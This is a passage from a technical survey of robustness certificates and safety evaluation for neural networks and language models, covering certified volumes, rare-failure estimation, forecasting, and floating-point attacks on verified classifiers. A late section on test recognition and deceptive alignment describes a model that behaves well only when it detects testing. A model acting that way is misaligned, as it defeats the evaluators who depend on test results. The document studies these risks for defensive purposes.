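If region A contains region B, then A permits everything that B permits, so A is at least as good, and its volume is at least as large. Often neither region contains the other, as with a ball and a long thin box, but volume still ranks them.

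Volume can also be used to compare regions when the state has mixed units. A vehicle's state may include a position in metres and an angle in radians, so the radius of the largest ball inside a region depends on the choice of units. Changing metres to centimetres, however, multiplies every volume by 100, so their ratios stay the same.

A larger certified volume doesn't always mean a better guarantee, because a larger region need not contain a smaller one. In the worked example, the safe left half of the input square has twice the area of the largest safe centred square. For an input at the origin, the centred square allows x1 and x2 to each change by up to 1/2, but the left half allows no increase in x1.

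### Stretching the noise for each input

Standard randomised smoothing adds equal noise to every coordinate and certifies a ball, which cannot extend past the nearest input with a different label. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, let the noise level σ_i differ between coordinates. The certified region is then an ellipsoid whose half-width along coordinate i is σ_i·r, where r depends on how clearly the winning class wins the vote. They measure its size by the *proxy radius*, which is the geometric mean of the n half-widths:

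proxy radius = r · (σ_1 · σ_2 · … · σ_n)^(1/n)

This is the n-th root of the volume, up to a constant factor, and it equals the ordinary radius when all the noise levels are equal.

For each input, ANCER starts from the best equal noise levels and adjusts them by gradient ascent to increase the proxy radius. Ideally, the ellipsoid's shortest half-width would never fall below the radius of the best ball, so the ellipsoid would always contain the ball. That constraint is hard to enforce, so the method instead rewards increases in the shortest half-width and keeps every noise level at or above its starting value. The ellipsoid can still fail to contain the ball, because r can fall as the noise grows.

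The table shows averages over test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. The last row uses a different noise distribution and measures distance as the sum of the changes to all pixel values.

| Network | Radius, equal noise tuned per image | Shortest half-width, ANCER | Proxy radius, ANCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained on noisy images | 1.117 | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for a large radius (MACER) | 1.007 | 1.136 | 1.481 |
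| ImageNet, trained on noisy images | 1.234 | 1.810 | 1.981 |
| ImageNet, sum of changes | 0.729 | 0.730 | 1.513 |

In the first three rows, the worst-case radius grew along with the volume. Eiras and colleagues attribute this to the stretched noise, which follows the shape of the decision boundary and so makes the vote clearer. In the last row, the proxy radius doubled, but the worst-case radius barely changed.

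Averages also hide the images that got a weaker worst-case guarantee. On the MACER network, ANCER matched or beat the other methods' volumes on 69% of test images, but matched or beat their worst-case radii on only 50%. An ellipsoid that matches or beats the other methods on worst-case radius (its shortest half-width) also does so on volume. So on about 19% of the images, ANCER matched or beat the other methods on volume but certified a smaller worst-case radius than at least one of them.

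Choosing the noise separately for each input creates another problem, because a certificate is valid only if the same noise applies throughout the region, but a neighbouring input would get its own noise levels. ANCER therefore stores every region it certifies. If a new region overlaps a stored one with a different label, ANCER shrinks the new region or abstains. The classifier's answers can depend on the order in which the inputs arrive, although Eiras and colleagues found almost no effect in practice.

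Using one set of stretched noise levels for every input would avoid this, but the best directions vary too much between images. On one CIFAR-10 network, averaging all the optimised noise levels gave a mean proxy radius of 0.379, compared with 0.565 for equal noise in every direction.

### Certifying directions that the classifier ignores

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) certifies much larger volumes by discarding part of each image before classifying it, since changes to the discarded part cannot affect the output. The method keeps only the directions in which the training images vary most, called the principal components. For CIFAR-10, it keeps 450 of 3,072 directions. Adding noise only in the kept directions then certifies a ball of some radius R there.

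The certified region contains every change whose kept part has length at most R, whatever its discarded part. The region is a cylinder whose cross-section is a 450-dimensional ball, and it extends without limit in the other 2,622 directions. To get a finite volume, Pfrommer and colleagues count only the part inside the unit cube of valid images, where each colour value spans a range of 1. They compute a lower bound on that volume.

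In the worked example, discarding x2 gives 2·relu(x1), the same network that training against the IBP bound favoured. The safe share of the square rises from 11/16 to 3/4, but the distance from the origin to the nearest violation is still 1/2. The new network outputs 0.8 at (0.4, 0.9), where the original outputs 1.3 and violates the specification.

The results below include results on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The last two columns give the side length of a cube with the same volume as the median certified region.

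| Method | Median volume, CIFAR-10 | Median volume, SVHN | Cube side, CIFAR-10 | Cube side, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | 10^−3,175 | 10^−1,578 | 0.093 | 0.306 |
| ANCER, without its memory | 10^−3,881 | 10^−4,031 | 0.055 | 0.049 |
| Standard smoothing | 10^−4,377 | 10^−4,280 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

Projected smoothing certifies a volume 706 orders of magnitude larger than ANCER's on CIFAR-10 and 2,453 orders larger on SVHN. The comparison favors ANCER, because without the memory its certificates are not mathematically valid and its volumes are too large. Projected smoothing's volumes exceed those of standard smoothing, which is valid, by 1,202 orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10 and 2,702 on SVHN. Relative to standard smoothing, projection reduced accuracy on unmodified images by 2.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on SVHN.

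### What 706 orders of magnitude means

Volume multiplies widths, and these images have 3,072 of them. Doubling every width multiplies the volume by 2^3,072, or about 10^925. To convert a gain in volume to an average gain in width, we take its 3,072nd root:

10^(706/3,072) ≈ 1.7 and 10^(2,453/3,072) ≈ 6.3

The certified regions are on average 1.7 times as wide as ANCER's on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 times as wide on SVHN. These improvements are substantial, but much less dramatic than they look when measured by volume. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so doubling every width would increase the certified volume by about 45,000 orders of magnitude.

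By the same arithmetic, small increases in the other widths can make up for the volume lost to one narrow direction. If one width of a 3,072-dimensional box shrinks by a factor of 1,000, increasing each of the others by 0.23% is more than enough to restore the volume, although the worst-case radius may now be 1,000 times smaller.

The certified region's shape matters just as much. On CIFAR-10, the median volume certified by standard smoothing is that of a ball with a radius of about 0.5. A cube with the same volume has a half-width of 0.019, so an attacker can move an image outside the cube by changing a single colour value by slightly more than that. To move the image outside the ball, the attacker would have to change that value by about 27 times as much.

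Projected smoothing does not reduce the worst-case radius in this way, but does not improve it much either. Pfrommer and colleagues found that the certified radii in the kept directions were very similar to those of standard smoothing, so nearly all the extra volume comes from the discarded directions.

Their volume bound is not even sensitive to the radius over most of its range. With p kept directions out of d, the bound is

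c_p · R^p · (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d − p)

where c_p is the volume of a p-dimensional ball of radius 1, and t depends on the image. A larger R makes the first factor bigger but leaves less room in the cube for the discarded directions. The bound peaks at R = p(1 − 2t)/(2d), and the method uses this smaller radius whenever the certified one exceeds it. With 450 directions out of 3,072, the peak is never above 0.073. A classifier with a certified radius of 0.08 and one with a radius of 0.5 would therefore get the same volume for the same image, although the second is far more robust.

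The extra volume does protect against something real. An attack confined to low-variance directions still fooled an ordinary classifier, although it needed per-pixel changes about four times as large as an unrestricted attack for similar success. Pfrommer and colleagues also attacked both smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10 while limiting how far the attack could move in high-variance directions:

| Largest change per pixel | Movement allowed in high-variance directions | Accuracy, standard smoothing | Accuracy, projected smoothing |
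|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0 | 76% | 79% |
| 32/255 | 0 | 59% | 79% |
| 8/255 | 1.0 | 34% | 35% |
| 16/255 | 1.0 | 28% | 35% |

Projection helps most when the attack is limited to directions the classifier ignores. In the third row, where the attack can use both kinds of direction, its advantage is one point.

### Larger boxes of weights that are less useful

The same question arises when a developer certifies a box of weights, as in the LID method. In principle, a box that contains another is at least as useful, because it includes the smaller box's best model for the new task. But Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that a box may be large only in directions that don't help with later tasks.

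Their own optimiser produced such boxes. In an example run, the size of the LID was still rising after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that gave the best accuracy on the second task appeared early. They suggest that the optimiser widened the ranges of weights that barely affect the output, while keeping the decisive weights almost fixed. The later boxes probably did not contain the earlier ones, because if they had, their best models would have been at least as good.

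The largest certified box can exclude a weight change that a smaller one allows. Suppose a model has two weights, and a box around their current values with half-widths a and b passes the safety check whenever 10a + b ≤ 1. The next task requires the first weight to move by 0.08. The largest box that passes has a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, so it excludes that change. A box with a = 0.09 and b = 0.1 allows it, with only 36% of the area.

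*Biasing* the search means choosing in advance which weights can move. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues scored the importance of each weight in two ways. Fisher information measures how strongly a weight affects the predictions, and synaptic intelligence measures how much its changes reduced the loss during training. They then tried two rules:

- Without data from the next task, freeze the weights that matter most for the current task, so that the others have more room.
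- With a small sample from the next task (a *lookahead buffer*), find the weights that matter most for that task and freeze the others.

Both rules were tested on the version of Split-MNIST in which the network must choose among all digits seen so far. Without biasing, accuracy on the second task was 0.20, slightly worse than random guessing among four digits. The table gives means and standard deviations over 15 random seeds.

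| Data used to choose the weights | Share of weights frozen | Synaptic intelligence | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next task | 50% | 0.37 ± 0.22 | 0.35 ± 0.18 |
| Next task | 80% | 0.67 ± 0.19 | 0.64 ± 0.26 |
| Next task | 82.5% | 0.73 ± 0.18 | 0.73 ± 0.15 |
| Next task | 90% | 0.39 ± 0.22 | 0.38 ± 0.25 |
| Next task | 95% | 0.07 ± 0.14 | 0.05 ± 0.12 |
| Current task | 5% | 0.39 ± 0.24 | 0.39 ± 0.25 |
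| Current task | 50% | 0.14 ± 0.11 | 0.14 ± 0.10 |

The spread is wide, so a single run could easily do much better or worse than the mean. With 15 seeds, the standard error of each mean of 0.73 is about 0.04 or 0.05. That is small enough to distinguish 0.73 from 0.39, the best result without lookahead data, but too large to show that freezing 82.5% is better than freezing 80%. The best of seven settings is also likely to look slightly better than it is.

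A box that freezes even one weight has zero volume in the full space of weights, as does the trivial LID that permits no updates. The most useful boxes in this experiment had zero volume by this measure.

Using lookahead data doesn't weaken the guarantee for the old task, because that guarantee depends only on the final certificate. But a developer who hasn't planned the next update won't have it. In the experiments on a linear layer over fixed language-model embeddings, lookahead biasing matched or beat the unbiased method in every setting tested, while biasing without lookahead data made little difference.

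### Which question each measure answers

| Measure | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case radius | How small a change, in the worst direction, could leave the region? | Room in all other directions |
| Volume | What share of a uniform distribution does the region cover? | Narrow directions, and where inputs really occur |
| d-th root of volume | How wide is the region on average? | Narrow directions |
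| Probability under the expected inputs | How often will a normal input fall inside? | Attacks and changes in the distribution |
| Calibrated safe set volume | Which safe set is larger once all have passed the same statistical test? | How bad the remaining violations are |
| Attainable performance | Can a good model or controller be found within the region? | Tasks that nobody has tested |

The d-th root ranks regions in the same order as volume, but a factor of 1.7 is easier to interpret than 706 orders of magnitude.

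Ranking regions by probability instead of volume can reverse their order. Suppose that in the worked example almost all inputs have x1 between 0 and 0.4 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1. The centred square of half-width 1/2 then covers nearly every input the system will receive, while the left half of the input square has twice the area but covers almost none.

In control, safe sets often come from a learned function without a proof, so one set may be larger only because it includes more unsafe states. It is fairer to calibrate the sets first, by shrinking each until it passes the same test on fresh samples with the same confidence, and then compare their volumes. Even then, if two sets both have a violation rate of 0.1%, the one with twice the volume contains twice the volume of unsafe states.

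For model updates, the most direct measure of a certified region is the performance that training can reach inside it, but this also depends on the new task and the training method. A developer who knows the next task can measure it by training inside several certified boxes and comparing the results. If the task is unknown, saving boxes that are wide in different directions is probably safer than keeping only the largest, although Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues leave the value of such boxes to future work.

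## What is known when a search for failures finds none?

Comparing certified regions requires a proof. For large language models, nobody can prove that a realistic set of prompts is safe, so the usual evidence is that testers searched for failures and found none. Such a search can miss failures, but every failure it finds is real, so the number found is a lower bound on the number that exist. When the search finds none, that bound is zero, which would be true without any search.

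A search that finds no failures is still some evidence that none exist. The strength of that evidence depends on how often similar searches miss failures that do exist, and we can measure that rate only on systems small enough to check exactly.

### How many failures an attack misses

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) makes this comparison on classifiers of handwritten digits. Its complete verifier represents whether each unstable ReLU is on or off with a 0-or-1 variable, then passes the problem to an integer-programming solver. The table covers five networks for which the solver settled every test image. An image counts as an error if the network misclassifies it, either unchanged or after some change of at most ε to each pixel.

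| Network | ε | Errors on unmodified images | Errors found by PGD attack | Exact errors | Relaxed upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

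In the last row, the PGD attack's figure was almost 10 percentage points too low and the relaxation's was 13.5 points too high. The attack's error understates how often it failed, because the network misclassifies 26.13% of the images even when they are unchanged. A harmful change existed for another 22.85% of the images. PGD failed to find one for 9.76% of all images, so it missed 43% of the cases where a harmful change existed. By the same calculation, it missed 11% on the first network.

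Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was far more likely to miss unsafe inputs when the smallest harmful change was close to ε. In those cases, unsafe inputs occupy only a small part of the permitted region, so they are harder to find.

These percentages describe one attack from 2017 on small networks, and attackers have better tools now. Nobody can repeat the comparison on a large language model, because there are no exact results to compare against.

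### Searches that stall

In the worked example, an attack can miss violations by starting where the slope is zero. Suppose PGD starts at a random point in the full input square and climbs towards higher outputs. If it starts in the right, top or bottom quarter, it reaches an input where y is 2, which violates the specification. If it starts in the left quarter, both ReLUs are off and the slope is zero, so the search never moves. A single random start therefore finds no violation a quarter of the time, although 31% of the square violates the specification.

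Five independent starts would all land in the left quarter only 0.1% of the time. Restarts work well here because the flat part is small. They would help little if the network were flat almost everywhere and its violations lay beyond a few steep ramps. This pattern is a form of gradient masking, which made CLEVER's results misleading.

Some published defences had a similar effect. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They circumvented seven by designing attacks that did not depend on the gradients these defences had made useless. Most of the apparent robustness had come from disabling the standard search, which left the harmful inputs in place.

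A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety if the developer built or trained the system to resist that search. It is stronger evidence if the testers designed the search afterwards, knowing how the defence works. The same problem arises with language models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that training against the failures one search method finds generally gives weak protection against other methods.

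### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A language model usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so it may refuse a harmful request 9,999 times and comply once. A tester who sends each request once will nearly always miss the failure.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They used 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without trying to trick the models. For each request, they compared a single response, built from the most likely word at each step, with 10,000 random responses. They used a second model to classify responses as harmful or not.

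| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column would make Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe, but repeated sampling separates them by ten percentage points.

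The last column depends heavily on the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would show at least one "harmful" response for 63% of requests. Olmo's 17.9% implies that the judge made this mistake less often on Olmo's responses, but its error rate on the other models' responses could be different.

Sampling 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They modify the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from this modified version, and correct for the change:

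estimate = average of h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives this response, and q(x) is the probability that the modified one does. Suppose the original model responds harmfully once in 10,000 times, the modified model does so half the time, and the ratio p/q is the same for every harmful response. Each harmful response then has a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the modified model are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or one in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

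On the benchmarks, these estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The direct sampling figures came from 10,000 samples, so the agreement is weak evidence that estimates far below one in 10,000 are accurate.

Importance sampling is correct on average, but a single run can be misleading. Suppose half of the original model's harmful responses are of a kind that the modified version almost never gives. Most runs will contain none of these, so their estimates will be about half the true rate. A rare run will contain one, and its very large weight will make the estimate far too high.

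Even an accurate estimate covers only one wording of one request. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request without adversarial intent could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

### Estimating rates below the sampling limit

Wu and Hilton studied failures too rare for direct sampling to find. They used three small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, which had one, two and four layers. They asked how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be a particular target, given random inputs of a specified kind, such as strings of Python code tokens. They found the true rates by running each model on 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion, and selected targets with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so direct sampling would almost always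 have reported zero.

One family of methods applies importance sampling to the inputs. It shifts the input distribution towards tokens that make the target more likely, then corrects for the shift. If these methods find no input that triggers the target, their estimate is also zero.

Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), needs no trigger. It splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and recombines them across runs, which turns n runs into n² artificial ones. Suppose a failure requires two independent quantities to both be in their top 0.1%, so the true rate is one in a million. In 10,000 runs, about ten are in the top 0.1% for each quantity, but probably none are for both. Recombining the runs gives 100 million pairs, and about 100 of them fail, which matches the true rate.

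The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the two quantities are independent. Quantities that are uncorrelated overall can still tend to peak together, and if these two did so ten times as often as they would by chance, the estimate would be ten times too low.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true rate p with the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and only 1.4 for one ten times too high, which suits a safety application. By this measure, importance sampling did best, followed by QLD. A simple bell-curve extrapolation was barely better than giving the same answer for every target.

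However, an estimate of zero has infinite loss. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other targets. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer would not have those true rates. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling estimates often fell to zero on the rarest targets, while QLD's estimates tended to be too high.

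Parulekar and Liu propose a method that applies nested sampling to the model's internal activations. It samples from a distribution fitted to those activations, and they traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. When over- and underestimates had similar penalties, the new method beat QLD on two models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates had much heavier penalties, QLD did better because it is biased upward. A developer worried about catastrophe might therefore reasonably choose QLD, even though it is less accurate.

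All these tests used single-token outputs and inputs made of independent random tokens. As Wu and Hilton point out, a developer could easily filter out one bad token, and the behaviours that cause concern involve long outputs or actions in the world.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely extreme whole responses are, without access to the tested model's internals. Its method, RareTrap, turns random numbers into prompts by choosing the tokens closest to random points in another model's internal representation, then uses nested sampling to estimate the probability. The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for excessively long responses, and ten of those models for endless repetition. As few as 200 prompts were enough for an estimate.

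The estimate is a probability under this artificial distribution of prompts, and it changes when a different model supplies the representation. Eshra and colleagues say that it does not measure how often the behaviour occurs in real use. It is mainly useful for comparing models on equal terms. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

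### Forecasting from a small test

A developer who tests a model on 1,000 queries may need to know how it will behave over a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest queries in the test. For each query they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random response shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if no response in the test is harmful, some queries have a higher elicitation probability than others.

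They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that the share of queries scoring above a high threshold should fall exponentially as the threshold rises. Plotted against the threshold, the logarithm of that share is then a straight line, which they fit to the test's ten highest scores and extend to larger numbers of queries.

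Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst query. For example, if the worst query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4, then −log p in base 10 falls from 6 to 4, and the factor is 2/3.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
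|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

A small measurement error changes the forecast a lot. If the exponent at 1,000 queries were 4.5 instead of 4, the forecast for a million queries would be 1.3% instead of 6.5%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. Most tests measured the probability of one specific harmful output or keyword, which takes much less computation than sampling whole responses. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores, so typical queries determine its forecast of the extremes.

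| Quantity forecast | Average error, extrapolating the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold (1,000 tests) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure if each query is asked once (1,000 tests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the worst query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If this figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is usually about right but sometimes very wrong, and a developer cannot tell from a single forecast whether it is one of the large misses.

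The forecast for the worst query was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. It is therefore safer than the bell curve, but much less reliable than a bound that holds 95% or 99% of the time.

Forecasting also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that the straight line continues. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but checking would require billions of queries.

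Later work has addressed the efficiency and accuracy of these forecasts. Angell and colleagues combine extreme value theory with their importance-sampling estimates to forecast the harm a judge detects instead of the probability of one fixed sentence. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) changes the model instead of the forecasting method. It splits the training tasks into a small set and a large one, forecasts the worst case on the large set from the small one, and fine-tunes the model to make these forecasts accurate. Better forecasts would help a developer decide whether to release a model, but making failures more predictable does not necessarily make them less frequent.

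### Guarantees for prompts and agents

A *statistical certificate* for a language model avoids extrapolation because it bounds the failure rate only under the distribution of prompts the tester sampled. Eshra and colleagues cite guarantees of this type by Chaudhary et al. (2025), but note that these guarantees lack resolution for very rare failures.

A few failures don't prevent a certificate. With three failures in 1,000 prompts, the rate is below about 0.8% with 95% confidence.

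A guarantee for an agent must cover the whole series of steps it takes towards a goal. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies a pipeline that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the kind of attack. Each step uses *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of possible labels instead of one. A fresh sample of labelled cases determines how large the sets must be to include the true label at least, say, 90% of the time.

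If each of two steps misses the true label 10% of the time, at least one of them may miss it up to 20% of the time. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the total allowed failure rate equally between the steps. It is always valid, but it is very strict for long tasks. To guarantee a total failure rate of at most 10% over 100 steps, each step could fail at most 0.1% of the time. At 1% per step, the correction guarantees nothing, and even if the failures were independent, only 37% of tasks would finish without a failure.

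The steps often fail on the same difficult inputs, which makes the total failure rate lower than the sum of the steps' failure rates. Li shows that subtracting the overlap between every pair of steps from this sum is invalid for three or more steps. Suppose three steps all fail on the same 10% of inputs. Their failure rates add up to 30%, and so do the three pairwise overlaps, so subtracting them all gives a total failure rate of zero when the true rate is 10%. Subtracting only two of the overlaps, chosen so that they link all three steps, gives 10%. Li proves that this method always gives a valid upper bound.

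In tests with six open language models and two datasets, the sets contained the true labels at both steps 92.7% of the time on average, against a target of 90%. When Li applied a classifier calibrated on one dataset to traffic from the other, the guarantee failed and the sets never contained the true label, even when the classifier's best guess was right in 78% of cases. At least 96% of the sets were empty, so an operator would have noticed the failure.

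Li's guarantee applies to labels in a short, fixed pipeline. A general-purpose agent chooses its own steps, and its actions change what it sees next, so there may be no fixed distribution to draw a calibration sample from.

### Short proofs about small transformers

Proofs do exist for very small transformers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) studied one-layer models that read several numbers and output the largest. They aimed to prove a lower bound on the models' accuracy over all inputs.

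The simplest proof is to run the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with sequence length. With 64 possible numbers and four positions, for example, there are about 17 million sequences (64^4).

A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the model works. Suppose the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof could then check, for each of the 64² = 4,096 pairs of numbers, that the larger gets enough extra attention, and assume the worst case for everything else. This takes much less computation, but the bound is looser because it combines worst cases that never occur together, as in interval bound propagation.

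The trade-off between the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound also tests the explanation behind the proof. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on judging explanations of models, describes the aim as the tightest possible bound from a proof that takes as little computation as possible. If an explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, the proof has to allow for more unexplained behaviour, so its bound is looser.

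Gross and colleagues identified "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle to scaling up this approach. The explanation leaves many small numbers with no pattern unaccounted for. Suppose 1,000 of these each shift an output by 0.01 up or down. If the signs are random, the shifts mostly cancel, and their sum rarely exceeds 1. But a proof that cannot use a pattern must allow for every shift being in the same direction, for a total of 10, and later layers can magnify this overestimate. The models in the paper had only one layer and performed a toy task, yet the researchers still could not greatly shorten one part of the proof.

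One approach is to replace worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for plain networks with random weights. It passes summary statistics, such as means and variances, from layer to layer without sampling. For the same amount of computation, it was sometimes over 100 times as accurate as sampling, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. These results may not carry over to trained models, because training gives weights structure that random weights lack. The method also produces an estimate rather than a proven bound.

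### What a clean test allows a developer to claim

According to Jones and colleagues, developers normally collect a set of test queries and flag a risk if any response shows the unwanted behaviour. They cite documents from OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. If no response is flagged, the zero-failure formula gives the strongest claim the test can support on its own:

| Clean independent trials | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Average failures in a billion uses at that rate |
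|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Users send language models billions of queries a day, so even the result in the middle row could still mean thousands of failures a day. An evaluation typically has hundreds or thousands of queries, which is closer to the first row.

The trials must also be independent. If a tester writes 300 scenarios and runs each 10,000 times, the three million runs sample only 300 scenarios. If all the runs are clean, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of scenarios would fail in such a test, which is a much weaker claim than a failure rate below one in a million uses.

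Developers can make the test more realistic. OpenAI's deployment simulation, for example, estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations that resemble real use. Eshra and colleagues report that OpenAI acknowledges the simulation's limited resolution for sufficiently rare behaviours. Realistic prompts make the estimated rate more relevant, but they don't reduce the number of trials needed.

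Some developers and researchers want to use such evidence in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A test that finds no failures can support one step in the argument, such as "on this distribution of prompts, the failure rate is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence". The developer must separately argue that real use resembles that distribution and that the remaining failures are acceptable. If a single failure would be catastrophic, a test of ordinary size cannot support the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe without other evidence, such as safeguards that limit the damage.

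### When tests stop resembling use

If no prompt is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in testing. For example, if c = 10 and the failure rate in testing is one in a million, the rate in use is at most one in 100,000.

Users who adapt make c very large. Someone who finds a prompt that works can send it again and share it, so a prompt that would almost never occur in a test may become common within a day. Users can also repeat a request. If a prompt produces a harmful response once in 1,000 attempts, someone who tries it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers do not adapt, and left changes in the distribution to later work. They suggest applying their forecasts to live traffic, which would let a developer notice rising risk and update the forecast as users change their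 behaviour.

A model that can recognise tests would undermine the evidence in a different way. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its failure rate in testing is one in 10,000, so 3,000 trials have a 74% chance of finding no failures. If they find none, the tester will conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%, when the rate in use is 1%. If the model recognised every test, no number of trials would reveal the misbehaviour.

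Wu and Hilton discuss an extreme form of this possibility, *deceptive alignment*, in which a model looks for signs of whether it is in training and behaves well only if it is. They suggest defining a distribution broad enough to give every input the model could meet in use at least a tiny probability, then estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour under it. The model could not hide such behaviour by recognising tests, because the distribution would include inputs that look exactly like real use.

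The estimator would have to estimate extremely low probabilities. Suppose a model misbehaves only after a particular sequence of five tokens, and its vocabulary has 48,262 tokens, as in Wu and Hilton's experiments. If every token is equally likely, five random tokens match the sequence with a probability of about 4 × 10^−24. The rarest outputs in those experiments had a probability of 10^−9, so the estimator would need to handle probabilities about 14 orders of magnitude lower, even though a user who knew the sequence could trigger the behaviour every time.

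## How can a property reported as verified still fail?

A proof can cover every input, including triggers too rare for any test to find, and still not guarantee that a system is safe. The proof is about a mathematical function, but a computer runs only an approximation of it. The program that produced the proof may have a bug, and the property it proved may leave out the harm people care about.

### Rounding errors

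Computers store most numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. In the worked example, the input (10^−20, 1) violates the specification because y is slightly above 1. A computer rounds the sum of the two inputs to exactly 1, so the violation disappears. Rounding is harmless here, but it can also turn a safe output into an unsafe one.

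Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such cases in image classifiers that MIPVerify, the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, had declared robust:

1. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust.
2. They used MIPVerify to find a permitted change that brought the classifier as close as possible to a mistake.
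3. They added random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding errors produced the mistake.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images with five implementations of the same network, some on a processor and some on a graphics card. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an input that contradicted the proof. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of 64 cases, while matrix multiplication on the same graphics card failed in 8. Jia and Rinard put every image at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so these are not error rates for ordinary images. But an attacker who controls the input can also put images at that edge.

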